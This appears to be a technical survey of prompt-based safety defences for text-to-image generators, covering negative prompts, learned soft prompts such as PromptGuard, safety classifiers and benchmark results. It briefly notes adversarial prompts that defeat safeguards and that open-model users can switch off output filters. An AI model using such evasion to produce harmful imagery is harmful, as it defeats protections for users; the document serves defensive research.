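# Universal safety prompts and prompt optimisation as a black-box defence for text-to-image generation

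## How a text prompt can be used as a safety measure

Text-to-image models generate pictures from a written description, called a prompt. People use well-known models such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Midjourney for book illustration, branding, game design and amusement. These models also produce nudity, gore and hateful imagery, sometimes even when users haven't asked for it. Developers usually respond by screening requests, screening finished images or retraining the model. Another approach is to change the text the model receives without changing the model.

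A service may attach the same safety prompt to every request, either in ordinary words or as a learned sequence of numbers, or it may use a second program to rewrite each request. Some systems check the resulting image and try again with different wording. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues point out in *DiSCO* (2026) that text is the one input all text-to-image systems share, so a method that works purely on text can in principle protect a model whose owner discloses nothing about how it works. A black-box defence is a method that only sends text to the model and receives images back.

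### From words to picture

Much of the research on these defences uses Stable Diffusion, a 2022 model whose parts anyone can inspect. Its tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A large table stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and stacking the prompt's vectors in order gives a matrix. A text encoder then processes the matrix as a whole, so the vector it produces for "bank" is different beside "river" than beside "money". The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

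The picture begins as random noise. A denoising network estimates the noise in the current version, removes a little of it and repeats this about 50 times. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which introduced this design, connects text and image through cross-attention, layers in which each region of the picture draws on the token vectors. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the text's influence at every step. All of this takes place in a compressed representation of the image, and a decoder then converts the result into pixels, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes.

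Operators can filter a model's input or output. An input filter checks the prompt and refuses some requests. An output filter is an image classifier that can withhold finished pictures. Stable Diffusion comes with an output filter that checks for 20 sensitive concepts.

A safety prompt enters at the start of this chain. Safety words go through the tokenizer like any other text, while learned vectors join the sequence at the table lookup. In both cases the encoder mixes them with the user's own tokens. In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) contrast this with chat models, which accept a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator that is separate from the user's message. Image models like Stable Diffusion have no such channel and treat all text as a description of the desired picture. A safety prompt therefore takes no automatic priority over the rest of the request and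 has to compete with it for influence on the image.

Newer systems generate images with multimodal language models, which handle text and pictures together. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) treats these models as a separate paradigm from diffusion models, with its own safety risks, and notes that researchers had hardly compared the two. Results from diffusion models may not apply to multimodal language models.

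### Why mild prompts can give inappropriate images

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, traced the problem to training data. Stable Diffusion learned from more than 2.32 billion English image-text pairs collected from the web, and its developers chose to keep images that the dataset's compilers had marked as potentially inappropriate. The researchers gave the model prompts that combined a country's name or adjective with the word "body", generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, and ran a nudity detector over them. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. The prompts don't mention nudity, so a list of forbidden words wouldn't block them.

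Ordinary captions can also produce unsafe images, though they rarely do. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave four models 500 captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday objects and scenes. Their classifier flagged between 0.27% and 0.73% of the generated images as unsafe. Some of the flagged images really were unsafe. For example, Stable Diffusion generated a sexually explicit picture from a caption about a stuffed teddy bear asleep on a woman's bosom.

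The same team estimated that 3.46% to 5.80% of the models' training images were unsafe, most of them in the political category, and named unfiltered data as the root cause of unsafe output. Their figures support this only loosely. A larger share of unsafe training images did not correspond to a larger share of unsafe output across the four models, though four are too few to settle the matter. DALL-E mini had the fewest hateful images in its training data but produced the most hateful pictures. The researchers suggest that how well a model understands prompts also matters, since a model that follows harmful prompts more closely will produce more harmful images.

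### What the other safeguards leave open

These findings count most against input filters, because these filters check a request before any image exists. Output filters check the image itself, but a user whose image is blocked gets a black square or nothing, and anyone running an open model can switch the filter off. Schramowski and colleagues gave the image generator on the website Lexica prompts whose images Stable Diffusion's own filter blocks, and it produced the images without restriction.

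Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and can suppress a concept such as nudity. But it requires access to the weights, takes computing time and, as Yuan and colleagues note, can make ordinary images worse. Filtering the training data helps unevenly. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual material before training the image network. *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the same 300 prompts. The share of images flagged by its classifiers fell from 63% to 45% for sexual prompts, but only from 49% to 45% overall, and it rose from 43% to 47% for harassment prompts.

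A prompt defence is meant to give the user a usable picture instead of a refusal, and it does not damage the model. However, the model retains everything it learned. Any wording that the defence fails to neutralise can elicit it, and an attacker who adapts will search for such wording.

### What the defender must have access to

There are three levels of access to a text-to-image model. A customer of a commercial service can send text and receive images. Someone who controls the text encoder can also insert vectors that don't correspond to any word. A defender with the full weights can compute gradients, which show how to change an input or a parameter to improve a chosen score.

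Preparing a defence can require more than using it does, so the two need separate columns.

| Form of defence | Access to the generator in preparation | Access to the generator in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | None, or text only for trial and error | Text only; a negative prompt needs its own input field |
| Learned vectors | Full weights, which stay unchanged | Text encoder |
| Trained rewriter | Text only | Text only |
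| Instructed language model as rewriter | None | Text only |
| Search with image feedback | Text only, to collect sample images | Text only, with many images per request |
| Gradient-based change of embedding and noise | None | Full weights |

PromptGuard requires more access to the model for training than for use. Training adjusts soft prompts, which are vectors that need not match any word, by backpropagating the denoising network's errors through that network and the text encoder. In use, the operator only adds the finished vectors to the encoder's embedding table and appends them to each request. POSI, the prompt rewriter by Wu and colleagues, is a language model trained using scores given to Stable Diffusion's images, and it needed no access to the generator's internals at any stage.

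A defence can leave the generator's weights unchanged and still not be black-box. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. For each request, it adjusts the encoded prompt and the random noise until a safety classifier's score falls below a threshold. Every adjustment uses gradients through the entire chain of denoising steps, so no outside customer could apply it to a closed service.

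Access also explains why "universal" has two meanings in this literature. Yuan and colleagues use it for one soft prompt that serves all requests. Wu and colleagues use it for one rewriter that serves many generators, though its output differs from request to request. A defence can have one of these properties without the other. A soft prompt is a set of positions in one encoder's vector space, and other encoders have different spaces. Stable Diffusion 2.0 replaced the text encoder of version 1.4, and the next major version, *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), has two encoders. Vectors trained for 1.4 have no defined meaning in these later versions, but a rewritten prompt is ordinary text that they can still take as input.

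### The common problem as a formula

For all their differences, these defences try to solve the same problem. Zhang and colleagues write it as follows:

$$\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{x\sim S(D(p))}\big[\mathrm{SafeImg}(x)=0\big]\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sem}(D(p),p)\ge\tau$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, and the defence $D$ turns it into $D(p)$, the text that the generator receives. $S$ is the whole system that processes this text, including any filters already in place. Generation starts from random noise, so the same text gives a different image $x$ each time, and the formula therefore uses the probability $\mathbb{P}$ of an unsafe image. $\mathrm{SafeImg}(x)$ is 1 for a safe image and 0 for an unsafe one. $\mathbb{E}_p$ averages over the prompts that the system receives. $\mathrm{Sem}$ measures how close $D(p)$ is in meaning to $p$, and $\tau$ is the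 minimum closeness that the designer will accept.

Without the condition on $\mathrm{Sem}$, the problem is trivial. A defence could replace every request with "a bowl of fruit", which would be almost perfectly safe but useless. The condition is not enough by itself, since it is fully satisfied by passing every prompt on unchanged, which gives no protection.

Between these extremes, the two aims conflict even when the user means no harm. For example, a faithful picture for the prompt "a school nurse cleaning a child's grazed knee" contains a little blood and perhaps a tearful face, and a cautious classifier may flag it. The rewrite "a school nurse talking to a smiling child" lowers that risk but leaves out the graze, which was the point of the picture. A stricter $\tau$ restores the grazed knee but also the risk. Wu and colleagues call safety and consistency with the original text inherently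 conflicting.

The formula does not specify which prompts to average over or how closely to follow a harmful request, and both choices affect every result. A defence tuned on hostile requests may do badly on innocent ones. Following a harmful request closely is only partly desirable, because some of its meaning has to be removed.

### Prompts, classifiers and scores

Most studies take $p$ from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which Schramowski and colleagues published with *Safe Latent Diffusion*. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The researchers searched Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, with 26 keywords and phrases and collected the prompts behind the top results. Lexica matches queries to the images rather than to their prompts,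 which probably explains why so many I2P prompts look innocent. Automatic scoring found only 1.5% of them toxic in wording, yet unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images in 39% of cases.

Researchers use automatic classifiers for $\mathrm{SafeImg}$. Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding with two learned vectors, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative content. NudeNet detects exposed body parts. Many studies combine the two and count an image as inappropriate if either flags it. The Multi-Headed Safety Classifier, from *Unsafe Diffusion*, has five small networks on top of CLIP's image encoder, one each for sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. It was trained on 60% of a set of 800 hand-labelled generated images and tested on the rest.

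Two rates summarise the classifiers' results. The inappropriate probability is the share of all generated images that the classifiers flag, usually with ten images per prompt. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts (prompts written to defeat safeguards) whose image counts as unsafe. This rate depends heavily on the attack, and a high value is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see unsafe images.

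Papers usually measure text alignment, the practical stand-in for $\mathrm{Sem}$, with CLIP or BLIP, which turn images and sentences into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. The score is the similarity between the generated image and the user's original prompt. *Unsafe Diffusion* uses BLIP rather than CLIP to reduce bias, because Stable Diffusion already contains CLIP's text encoder. Some papers report CLIP distance, where lower is better, and others report CLIP similarity, where higher is better.

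When a harmful prompt asks for nudity, a defence that removes it also lowers the alignment score, which measures how well the image matches the prompt. Researchers therefore also measure alignment on harmless COCO captions, where any drop is undesirable.

### How classifier errors enter the results

No published rate is a direct count of unsafe images. Suppose a share $u$ of the images is truly unsafe, the classifier catches a share $r$ of those (its recall), and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones. The study will then report

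$$r\,u + f\,(1-u).$$

If a defence removed every unsafe image, the reported rate would still be $f$, the classifiers' false-positive rate. Schramowski and colleagues reached this limit. Their strongest setting left 9% of images flagged, which is roughly the false-positive rate they estimated for their classifiers.

False alarms also make a defence look weaker than it is. If the detector has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 9%, a true fall from 40% to 10% unsafe images appears as a fall from about 35% to 16%, so a reduction of three quarters looks like a little more than half.

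The error rates vary with the images. On the test set of *Unsafe Diffusion*, Q16 had a recall of 73% and a precision of 49%, so annotators considered about half of the images it flagged safe. Given the proportion of unsafe images in the labelled set, it must have flagged nearly 30% of the safe ones, far more than the 9% above. The Multi-Headed classifier reached 78% recall and 87% precision, but it had an advantage because its test images came from the same small pool as its training images.

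A larger test a year later gave less favourable results. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories and scored classifiers by F1, an average of precision and recall that is 1 for a perfect classifier. Q16 and NudeNet together reached 0.665. The Multi-Headed classifier scored 0.757 on sexual images but only 0.426 on violent ones and 0.292 on hateful ones. NudeNet scored 0.650 on real photographs and 0.596 on generated images. When the researchers redrew unsafe photographs as oil paintings, three classifiers trained on real photographs, including Q16 and NudeNet, recognised fewer of them as the style grew stronger.

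That last result matters particularly for prompt defences because a rewrite that pushes an image towards a painterly style could lower the reported rate without making the content any safer. Human judgement isn't a firm standard for correcting this, since the three annotators of *UnsafeBench* agreed with one another only moderately.

The measured probability of inappropriate images can depend heavily on the classifier. Wu and colleagues judged unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on their 300 I2P prompts with two sets of classifiers. The inappropriate probability was 0.49 by Q16 and NudeNet and 0.25 by the Multi-Headed classifier. For harassment the gap was wider, at 0.43 against 0.11. On a separate set of 30 prompts built from a template, the two results were close, at 0.72 by Q16 and NudeNet and 0.74 by the Multi-Headed classifier. Scores from one set of classifiers therefore can't be converted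 into scores from the other with a single ratio.

Studies that use the same classifiers can still report different baselines. Schramowski and colleagues (2022) and Wu and colleagues (2024) both used Q16 and NudeNet on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but for sexual prompts the first study reported a baseline of 0.35 and the second 0.63. Wu and colleagues used a smaller selection of prompts. They also counted exposed breasts, buttocks, armpits and bellies, among other parts, while Schramowski and colleagues counted only genitalia. An image of a man in swimming trunks could therefore be flagged under the 2024 criteria but not the 2022 ones.

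A defence with a reported figure of 10% in one paper may therefore be no better than one with 20% in another. It is fairer to compare the same generator with and without the defence, using the same prompts and classifier. The comparison is more convincing if that classifier was not used to build the defence. Wu and colleagues had trained their rewriter using Q16's outputs, so they also evaluated it with the Multi-Headed classifier. This check is only partly independent, because both classifiers process images with CLIP and may share its weaknesses.

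## A fixed list of unwanted content (negative prompts)

The simplest universal safety prompt is a list of unwanted content that an operator applies to every request. The operator puts the list in a second text input, the negative prompt, and leaves the user's prompt unchanged. This requires no training, and the operator can change the policy by editing the list.

### How guidance uses a second prompt

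Negative prompts work through classifier-free guidance, the technique that strengthens the text's influence on the picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed it as a way to trade variety for image quality. During training, the developers occasionally replace a caption with an empty string, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. The same network therefore learns to estimate noise both with and without a description. At each step of generation it makes both estimates, and the sampling program combines them:

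$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,p) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $p$ is the user's prompt and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The guidance scale $s$ is at least 1. When $s = 1$, the estimate for the empty prompt cancels out and only the estimate for the user's prompt remains. Higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes.

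A negative prompt $n$ takes the place of the empty prompt:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,n) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x_t,p) - \epsilon(x_t,n)\big] = s\,\epsilon(x_t,p) - (s-1)\,\epsilon(x_t,n)$$

The minus sign steers the picture away from whatever $n$ describes. The network still makes two estimates per step, so the list adds no computing time.

A made-up example with two numbers shows the effect. Real estimates contain thousands of numbers with no such neat meanings. Suppose the first number is the push towards a beach scene and the second is the push towards nudity. (The program subtracts estimated noise, so these pushes have the opposite sign to the estimates, but the same formula applies.) The prompt "a woman on a beach" gives (0.6, 0.3), the empty prompt gives (0.1, 0.1), and the negative prompt "nudity" gives (0.1, 0.5). With $s = 4$, ordinary guidance gives

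$$(0.1,\,0.1) + 4\,\big[(0.6,\,0.3) - (0.1,\,0.1)\big] = (2.1,\,0.9)$$

and the negative prompt gives

$$(0.1,\,0.5) + 4\,\big[(0.6,\,0.3) - (0.1,\,0.5)\big] = (2.1,\,-0.3).$$

The push towards the beach is unchanged, while the push towards nudity has become a slight push away from it.

The result depends on how strongly the user's prompt pulls towards the unwanted content. If the user asks for nudity and the prompt gives (0.6, 0.9), the negative prompt lowers the second number from 3.3 to 2.1, which is still a strong push towards nudity. The second number falls below zero only if the negative prompt's pull is more than $s/(s-1)$ times the user's, or four thirds in this example. A negative prompt can also weaken harmless content. If the training data contained many nudes on beaches, "nudity" might give (0.3, 0.5), and the push towards the beach would drop from 2.1 to 1.5.

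A negative prompt also takes effect later than the user's prompt. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps. When the word "glasses" was in the user's prompt, it acted on a woman's face within the first four steps. When it was in the negative prompt, it reached the face only at the eighth. The network makes separate estimates for the two prompts, so a negative prompt can act on a face only after the user's prompt has begun to form one. In one failed attempt to remove an object, the negative prompt reached the right place only at step eight, when the object was almost complete.

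The researchers also found that a negative prompt can produce the object it names. When they applied "glasses" for only the first three steps, the finished picture contained glasses, but without the negative prompt it had none. A safety list normally applies at every step, so this result does not show that such lists add the content they name. Ban and colleagues removed objects more cleanly by applying the negative prompt only during the middle steps, but that requires control over individual steps.

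### Measured reductions

Wu and colleagues used a negative prompt as a baseline in their 2024 tests of POSI, their prompt rewriter. Their list of 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity", "blood" and "weapons", comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion*. In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) had already tested the same list, preceded by "an image showing", on 11 open models. They ran the whole I2P benchmark on each model, generating over 1.5 million images. Both teams measured the inappropriate probability with Q16 and NudeNet.

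| Generator | Study | Prompts | Without list | With list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wu and colleagues | 300 from I2P | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wu and colleagues | 30 from a template | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wu and colleagues | 300 from I2P | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wu and colleagues | 30 from a template | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Brack and colleagues | All of I2P | 0.38 | 0.16 |
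| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Brack and colleagues | All of I2P | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MultiFusion | Brack and colleagues | All of I2P | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Brack and colleagues | All of I2P | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Paella | Brack and colleagues | All of I2P | 0.55 | 0.40 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P prompts, the share of flagged images fell by 22 percentage points in both studies. This was a relative reduction of 58% in the earlier study but 45% in the later one, which had a higher baseline and counted more exposed body parts as inappropriate.

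The second classifier that Wu and colleagues used, the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier, showed a smaller benefit. On version 1.4, the rate fell from 0.25 to 0.17 for I2P prompts and from 0.74 to 0.58 for template prompts. It fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for sexual prompts, but only from 0.27 to 0.24 for violent ones. Measured with Q16 and NudeNet, the rate for violent prompts fell from 0.43 to 0.23. It is unclear which result is closer to the truth, because the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier is poor at recognising violence.

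The list also fails on some prompts, which average results don't show. Brack and colleagues estimated that, with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the worst prompt in a random group of 25 produces inappropriate images 97% of the time without the list and still 80% of the time with it. The list therefore gives little protection to a user who happens to write such a prompt, or to the operator if that user keeps trying.

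The same list removed 81% of the flagged images from MultiFusion but only 27% from Paella. MultiFusion combines the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a more capable text encoder based on a language model, and the researchers credit the encoder for the better result. That explanation is plausible but rests mainly on one pair of models. An operator can't assume that a list tested on one generator will work as well on another.

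Brack and colleagues also argue that a model should see inappropriate images in training so that it can learn what to avoid. Filtering the training data did little by itself. The rate for sexual prompts was 0.29 in the unfiltered version 1.4 and 0.23 in the filtered version 2.0. The list lowered the rate to 0.09 in version 1.4 and 0.06 in version 2.0. These figures support using a list, but they do not show that filtering makes the list less effective.

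The benchmark probably overstates how well this list works, because five of the seven I2P categories (hate, harassment, violence, sexual content and illegal activity) appear in the list almost word for word. The results are weak evidence about harmful content that the list does not name.

The harm to ordinary requests is less clear, since Brack and colleagues did not test harmless captions. A list that includes "weapons" will steer the model away from swords even when the request is for a picture of a museum's collection of them. Lists meant to improve image quality raise a similar problem. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) criticises the negative prompt that Freepik suggests for its F-Lite model, which includes "missing limbs" and "disfigured face". If applied to every request, this prompt would steer pictures away from people who have lost a limb or have a facial difference.

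Semantic Guidance (SEGA) and Safe Latent Diffusion are more selective than a negative prompt. SEGA keeps the empty prompt in the guidance formula and adds a separate term for the unwanted content. Brack and colleagues found that it matched or beat the negative prompt on all 11 models, reaching 0.12 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and in their example images it changed less of the picture. Safe Latent Diffusion also uses a separate term, whose strength adapts to the request. In tests by Wu and colleagues, its strongest setting reached 0.18, compared with 0.27 for the negative prompt. Both methods change the guidance formula, so a customer who can only send text can't use them.

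### Writing the prohibition into the ordinary prompt

A customer without a negative-prompt field could add "no nudity" to the ordinary prompt. Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt*, a help page for the Imagen generator, warns against such wording. In its example, "a rainy city street at night with no people", the model may treat "people" as something to include. The page recommends deleting "with no people" and entering "people" as the negative prompt. The guidance formula then subtracts the negative prompt's effect, so the exclusion doesn't depend on the generator interpreting "no" correctly.

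Recent generators still handle negation badly. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of prompts such as "an ambulance is on the road" and "there is not an ambulance on the road". Human raters looked at images from two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, for 300 pairs. The negated concept was still visible in 87.3% of the images. The prompts also included indirect negations such as "unopened", but in automatic scoring the open models responded least to plain grammatical forms such as "no streetlights".

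Closed models did somewhat better. The researchers scored each pair of images by how much less confidently image-recognition models detected the concept after negation, with 1 as a perfect score. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the three open models averaged 0.027. The absolute scores probably understate how well negation worked, because two of the three recognition models gave both images in a pair almost the same confidence score on average. The human ratings are better evidence that the problem is large, but they cover only open models.

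*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on negated colours, materials and spatial relations, such as "a non-red cup". The cup had to appear, so a model couldn't pass by leaving it out. Nine of the 11 model configurations did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0% on positive statements to 31.3% on negated ones. In 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt ruled out. Accuracy also fell as statements were added, and no configuration got more than 28.1% of images right when the prompt contained two negated statements. A list of 20 prohibitions would be much harder for a generator to follow.

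These benchmarks compare "no X" with "X". For a safety prompt, an operator most needs to know whether adding "no X" to a harmless request is better or worse than not mentioning X, and neither benchmark tests this. Elfatairy and colleagues acknowledge that they lack such a control. Both benchmarks also use everyday objects and properties, so the failure rates for nudity or violence could differ. Still, the results give good reason to test a written prohibition on the generator in question before relying on it.

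### Models that have already unlearned the content

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that a list doesn't combine well with unlearning, which is fine-tuning that suppresses a concept in the model's weights. They used DUO, an unlearning method that trains on pairs of unsafe and safe images, to make four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different strengths of unlearning. They then added either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE, which alters the vectors of words in the user's prompt when they come close to unwanted terms. Both rely on a written list, although neither is the plain negative-prompt field.

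The nudity test used 95 adversarial prompts, and the violence test used 150 I2P prompts that were especially likely to produce inappropriate images. Both tests measured defense success rate, which is the share of images that NudeNet (for nudity) or Q16 (for violence) classifies as safe. They also measured prior preservation, which is how closely each image resembles the one that the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes from the same prompt. Higher values mean a closer match.

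The researchers report marginal gains for violence and losses for nudity in the trade-off between defense success and preservation, although defense success alone often rose. For violence, adding Safe Latent Diffusion to the most lightly unlearned version raised defense success from 0.19 to 0.58, with preservation at 0.83. A more strongly unlearned version achieved almost the same result without any list, at 0.61 and 0.82. For nudity, the most lightly unlearned version with SAFREE reached 0.57 and 0.68, while a more strongly unlearned version alone did better on both measures, at 0.93 and 0.70.

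"Ineffective" is too strong a word for some of the violence results. For one version, Safe Latent Diffusion raised defense success from 0.61 to 0.76, while preservation fell only from 0.82 to 0.78. None of the four versions did as well on both measures without it. The study also covers only one unlearning method.

Shin and colleagues attribute the poor fit to unlearning, after which a term such as "sexual acts" no longer evokes the content it names. In the guidance formula, the estimate for the negative prompt would then be close to the estimate for an empty prompt, so subtracting it would have little effect. Yet the model can still produce the content in response to other inputs, including adversarial prompts. The plain negative prompt should have the same weakness, though the researchers did not test it.

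To fix this, they replace the written list with a learned vector. They collect harmful images, adjust a vector until the unlearned model can use it to reconstruct them, and then steer generation away from that vector. For nudity, this raised defense success for the lightest version with Safe Latent Diffusion from 0.48 to 0.94, while preservation fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The search takes about 15 minutes per model but needs gradients through the denoising network. Customers of a closed service can't access those gradients and may not know whether the provider has unlearned anything.

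### Which services offer the field

Anyone who runs an open diffusion model with classifier-free guidance can set a negative prompt. However, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* notes that negative prompts are not recommended for the version of Stable Diffusion used in that study.

Among commercial services, Google Cloud documents an optional negative-prompt field for Imagen. Version 3.0-generate-001 accepts the field and 3.0-generate-002 does not, according to *imagen api*, an unofficial copy of Google's technical reference. ZenMux gives access to many providers' generators through one interface. Its manual, *generate images*, lists Google Imagen, Kling and Tongyi Wanxiang as accepting negative prompts, but does not list OpenAI, whose image models the interface also offers. A provider can withdraw the field at any time, so a defence that depends on it may stop working after an upgrade.

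If a service has a negative prompt field, whoever sends the request controls it. A company that builds an app on such a service therefore has to put its safety list in the field itself, along with anything users enter there.

If a service has no negative-prompt field, customers can't recreate the method themselves. The method subtracts one noise estimate from another at every generation step, but the service returns only the finished picture. A second request for the unwanted content would produce another picture, which customers couldn't subtract from the first during generation. A fixed safety text therefore has to go into the main prompt.

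## One learned suffix for every request (PromptGuard, PromptSan, PromptSafe)

An operator who controls the text encoder can attach a soft prompt to each request. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that can't be typed as text. A training program adjusts these vectors in small steps until requests that contain them produce safer pictures. The program can change any number in a vector by a thousandth and measure whether the result improves, which it couldn't do with words because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

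After training, the operator attaches the same fixed vectors to every request. PromptGuard, PromptSan-Suffix and PromptSafe all work this way, and all three were developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They differ mainly in what they learn from and in whether they apply the vectors at full strength to every request.

### How PromptGuard learns from pairs of images

PromptGuard, which Yuan and colleagues revised in May 2026, builds on textual inversion. Textual inversion teaches a generator a new "word" for an object by adjusting one vector until prompts containing the word reproduce a few example pictures. PromptGuard's new words stand for safety, so its example pictures must show safe answers to unsafe requests.

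The researchers make these examples in pairs. They generate unsafe images from malicious prompts, have a language model write an editing instruction for each one, and apply the instruction with SDEdit. SDEdit adds noise to an image and denoises it under a new description, so the new image keeps much of the old layout. For example, a nude figure reading in a chair by a window might become a clothed figure in the same chair. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PromptGuard's training set contains 760 unsafe images, 760 edited versions and 1,000 harmless images with captions.

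Training adjusts only the soft prompt, using the generator's ordinary task of estimating the noise added to a picture. The network receives the prompt and the soft prompt together as its text. For a malicious prompt, the loss falls when the network reconstructs the safe counterpart well and the unsafe original badly. For a harmless caption, the loss falls when the network still reconstructs the matching picture well. A weight, λ, sets how strongly training suppresses unsafe images.

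A higher λ generally makes images safer but less faithful to the prompt, though not smoothly. For sexual prompts, the share of unsafe images was 38.5% at λ = 0.1, 12.0% at 0.4, 30.5% at 0.5 and 3.5% at 0.7. The jump at 0.5 suggests that training runs vary a good deal, so an operator should test each trained vector instead of relying on a recommended setting. For political prompts, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced the share of unsafe images from 26.5% to 6.0%, but also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 26.22 to 22.29.

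### Why PromptGuard has four vectors

PromptGuard learns separate vectors for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content and appends them all to the user's prompt. Yuan and colleagues prefer this to one jointly trained vector because they consider the combination more reliable and because an operator can add a category without retraining the others.

Their tests of single vectors show that the vectors are specialised. On sexual prompts, the vector trained on sexual content left 12.0% of images unsafe, compared with 41.2% for the one trained on political content. On political prompts, the sexual vector left 33.2% unsafe and the political one 12.5%. On violent prompts, however, the sexual vector did better (15.0%) than the vector trained on violence (22.0%). The researchers suspect that their violent training and test prompts don't match well.

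With all four vectors together, 1.5% of images from sexual prompts and 5.2% from violent prompts were unsafe, far below the rates with any single vector. For political prompts, 12.2% of images were unsafe, almost the same as with the political vector alone.

Part of the gain may come from having more vectors. Yuan and colleagues later added a fifth category, self-harm, for which unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 44.5% unsafe images. The original four vectors, none of them trained on a self-harm category, reduced this to 14.5%. The self-harm vector alone reduced it only to 23.5%, and all five together reduced it to 10.3%. Adding the fifth vector also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 25.96 to 25.68. These comparisons support combining vectors, but they don't measure how well a single vector trained on all the categories would have done.

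### PromptGuard's results

Yuan and colleagues re-sorted I2P's prompts with GPT-4o and took the violent, political and disturbing ones. They considered I2P's sexual prompts poor, so they used NSFW-200 for that category. Jing and colleagues later used the same benchmark to compare PromptGuard with their own method, PromptSafe. Both teams counted the images that the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier flagged.

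| Prompts | No defence (Yuan and colleagues) | PromptGuard (Yuan and colleagues) | No defence (Jing and colleagues) | PromptGuard (Jing and colleagues) | PromptSafe (Jing and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 71.2% | 1.5% | 72.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Violent | 30.0% | 5.2% | 28.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Political | 36.2% | 12.2% | 32.8% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Disturbing | 19.5% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
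| Average | 39.2% | 5.8% | 38.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% |

The close agreement on PromptGuard is valuable because research teams seldom reproduce each other's safety figures so well, and Jing and colleagues had no incentive to make a competitor look good. It confirms that the method works on these prompts, as measured by this classifier, but it doesn't correct for the classifier's errors, which are large for violence.

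Yuan and colleagues therefore used a second judge, LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess images against a safety policy. On average, it flagged 6.2% of PromptGuard's images, similar to the first classifier's figure, but it flagged 11.8% of the images from violent prompts, more than twice the first classifier's figure. The researchers avoided large-scale human evaluation because it would have exposed people to harmful images, so both sets of results come from automatic judges.

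Of the seven other defences tested, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) came closest to PromptGuard on average. UCE edits the model's weights to erase named concepts. It nearly matched PromptGuard on sexual prompts, with 1.8% of images unsafe, but 29.8% of its images from political prompts were unsafe. On adversarial prompts from two existing attacks, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, PromptGuard averaged 2.4% unsafe images, compared with 60.5% for the unprotected model.

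PromptGuard made results for harmless requests moderately worse. On COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 26.52 to 25.96. LPIPS, which measures how much an image differs from a reference photograph in ways people notice (lower is better), rose slightly from 0.637 to 0.646. Yuan and colleagues write that PromptGuard had a higher CLIP score than the seven other methods, but in their own results it scored lower than SafeGen, a fine-tuning method (26.56), Stable Diffusion's output filter (26.46) and Stable Diffusion 2.1 (26.28). In the retest, the CLIP score fell somewhat more with PromptGuard, from 26.56 to 25.75.

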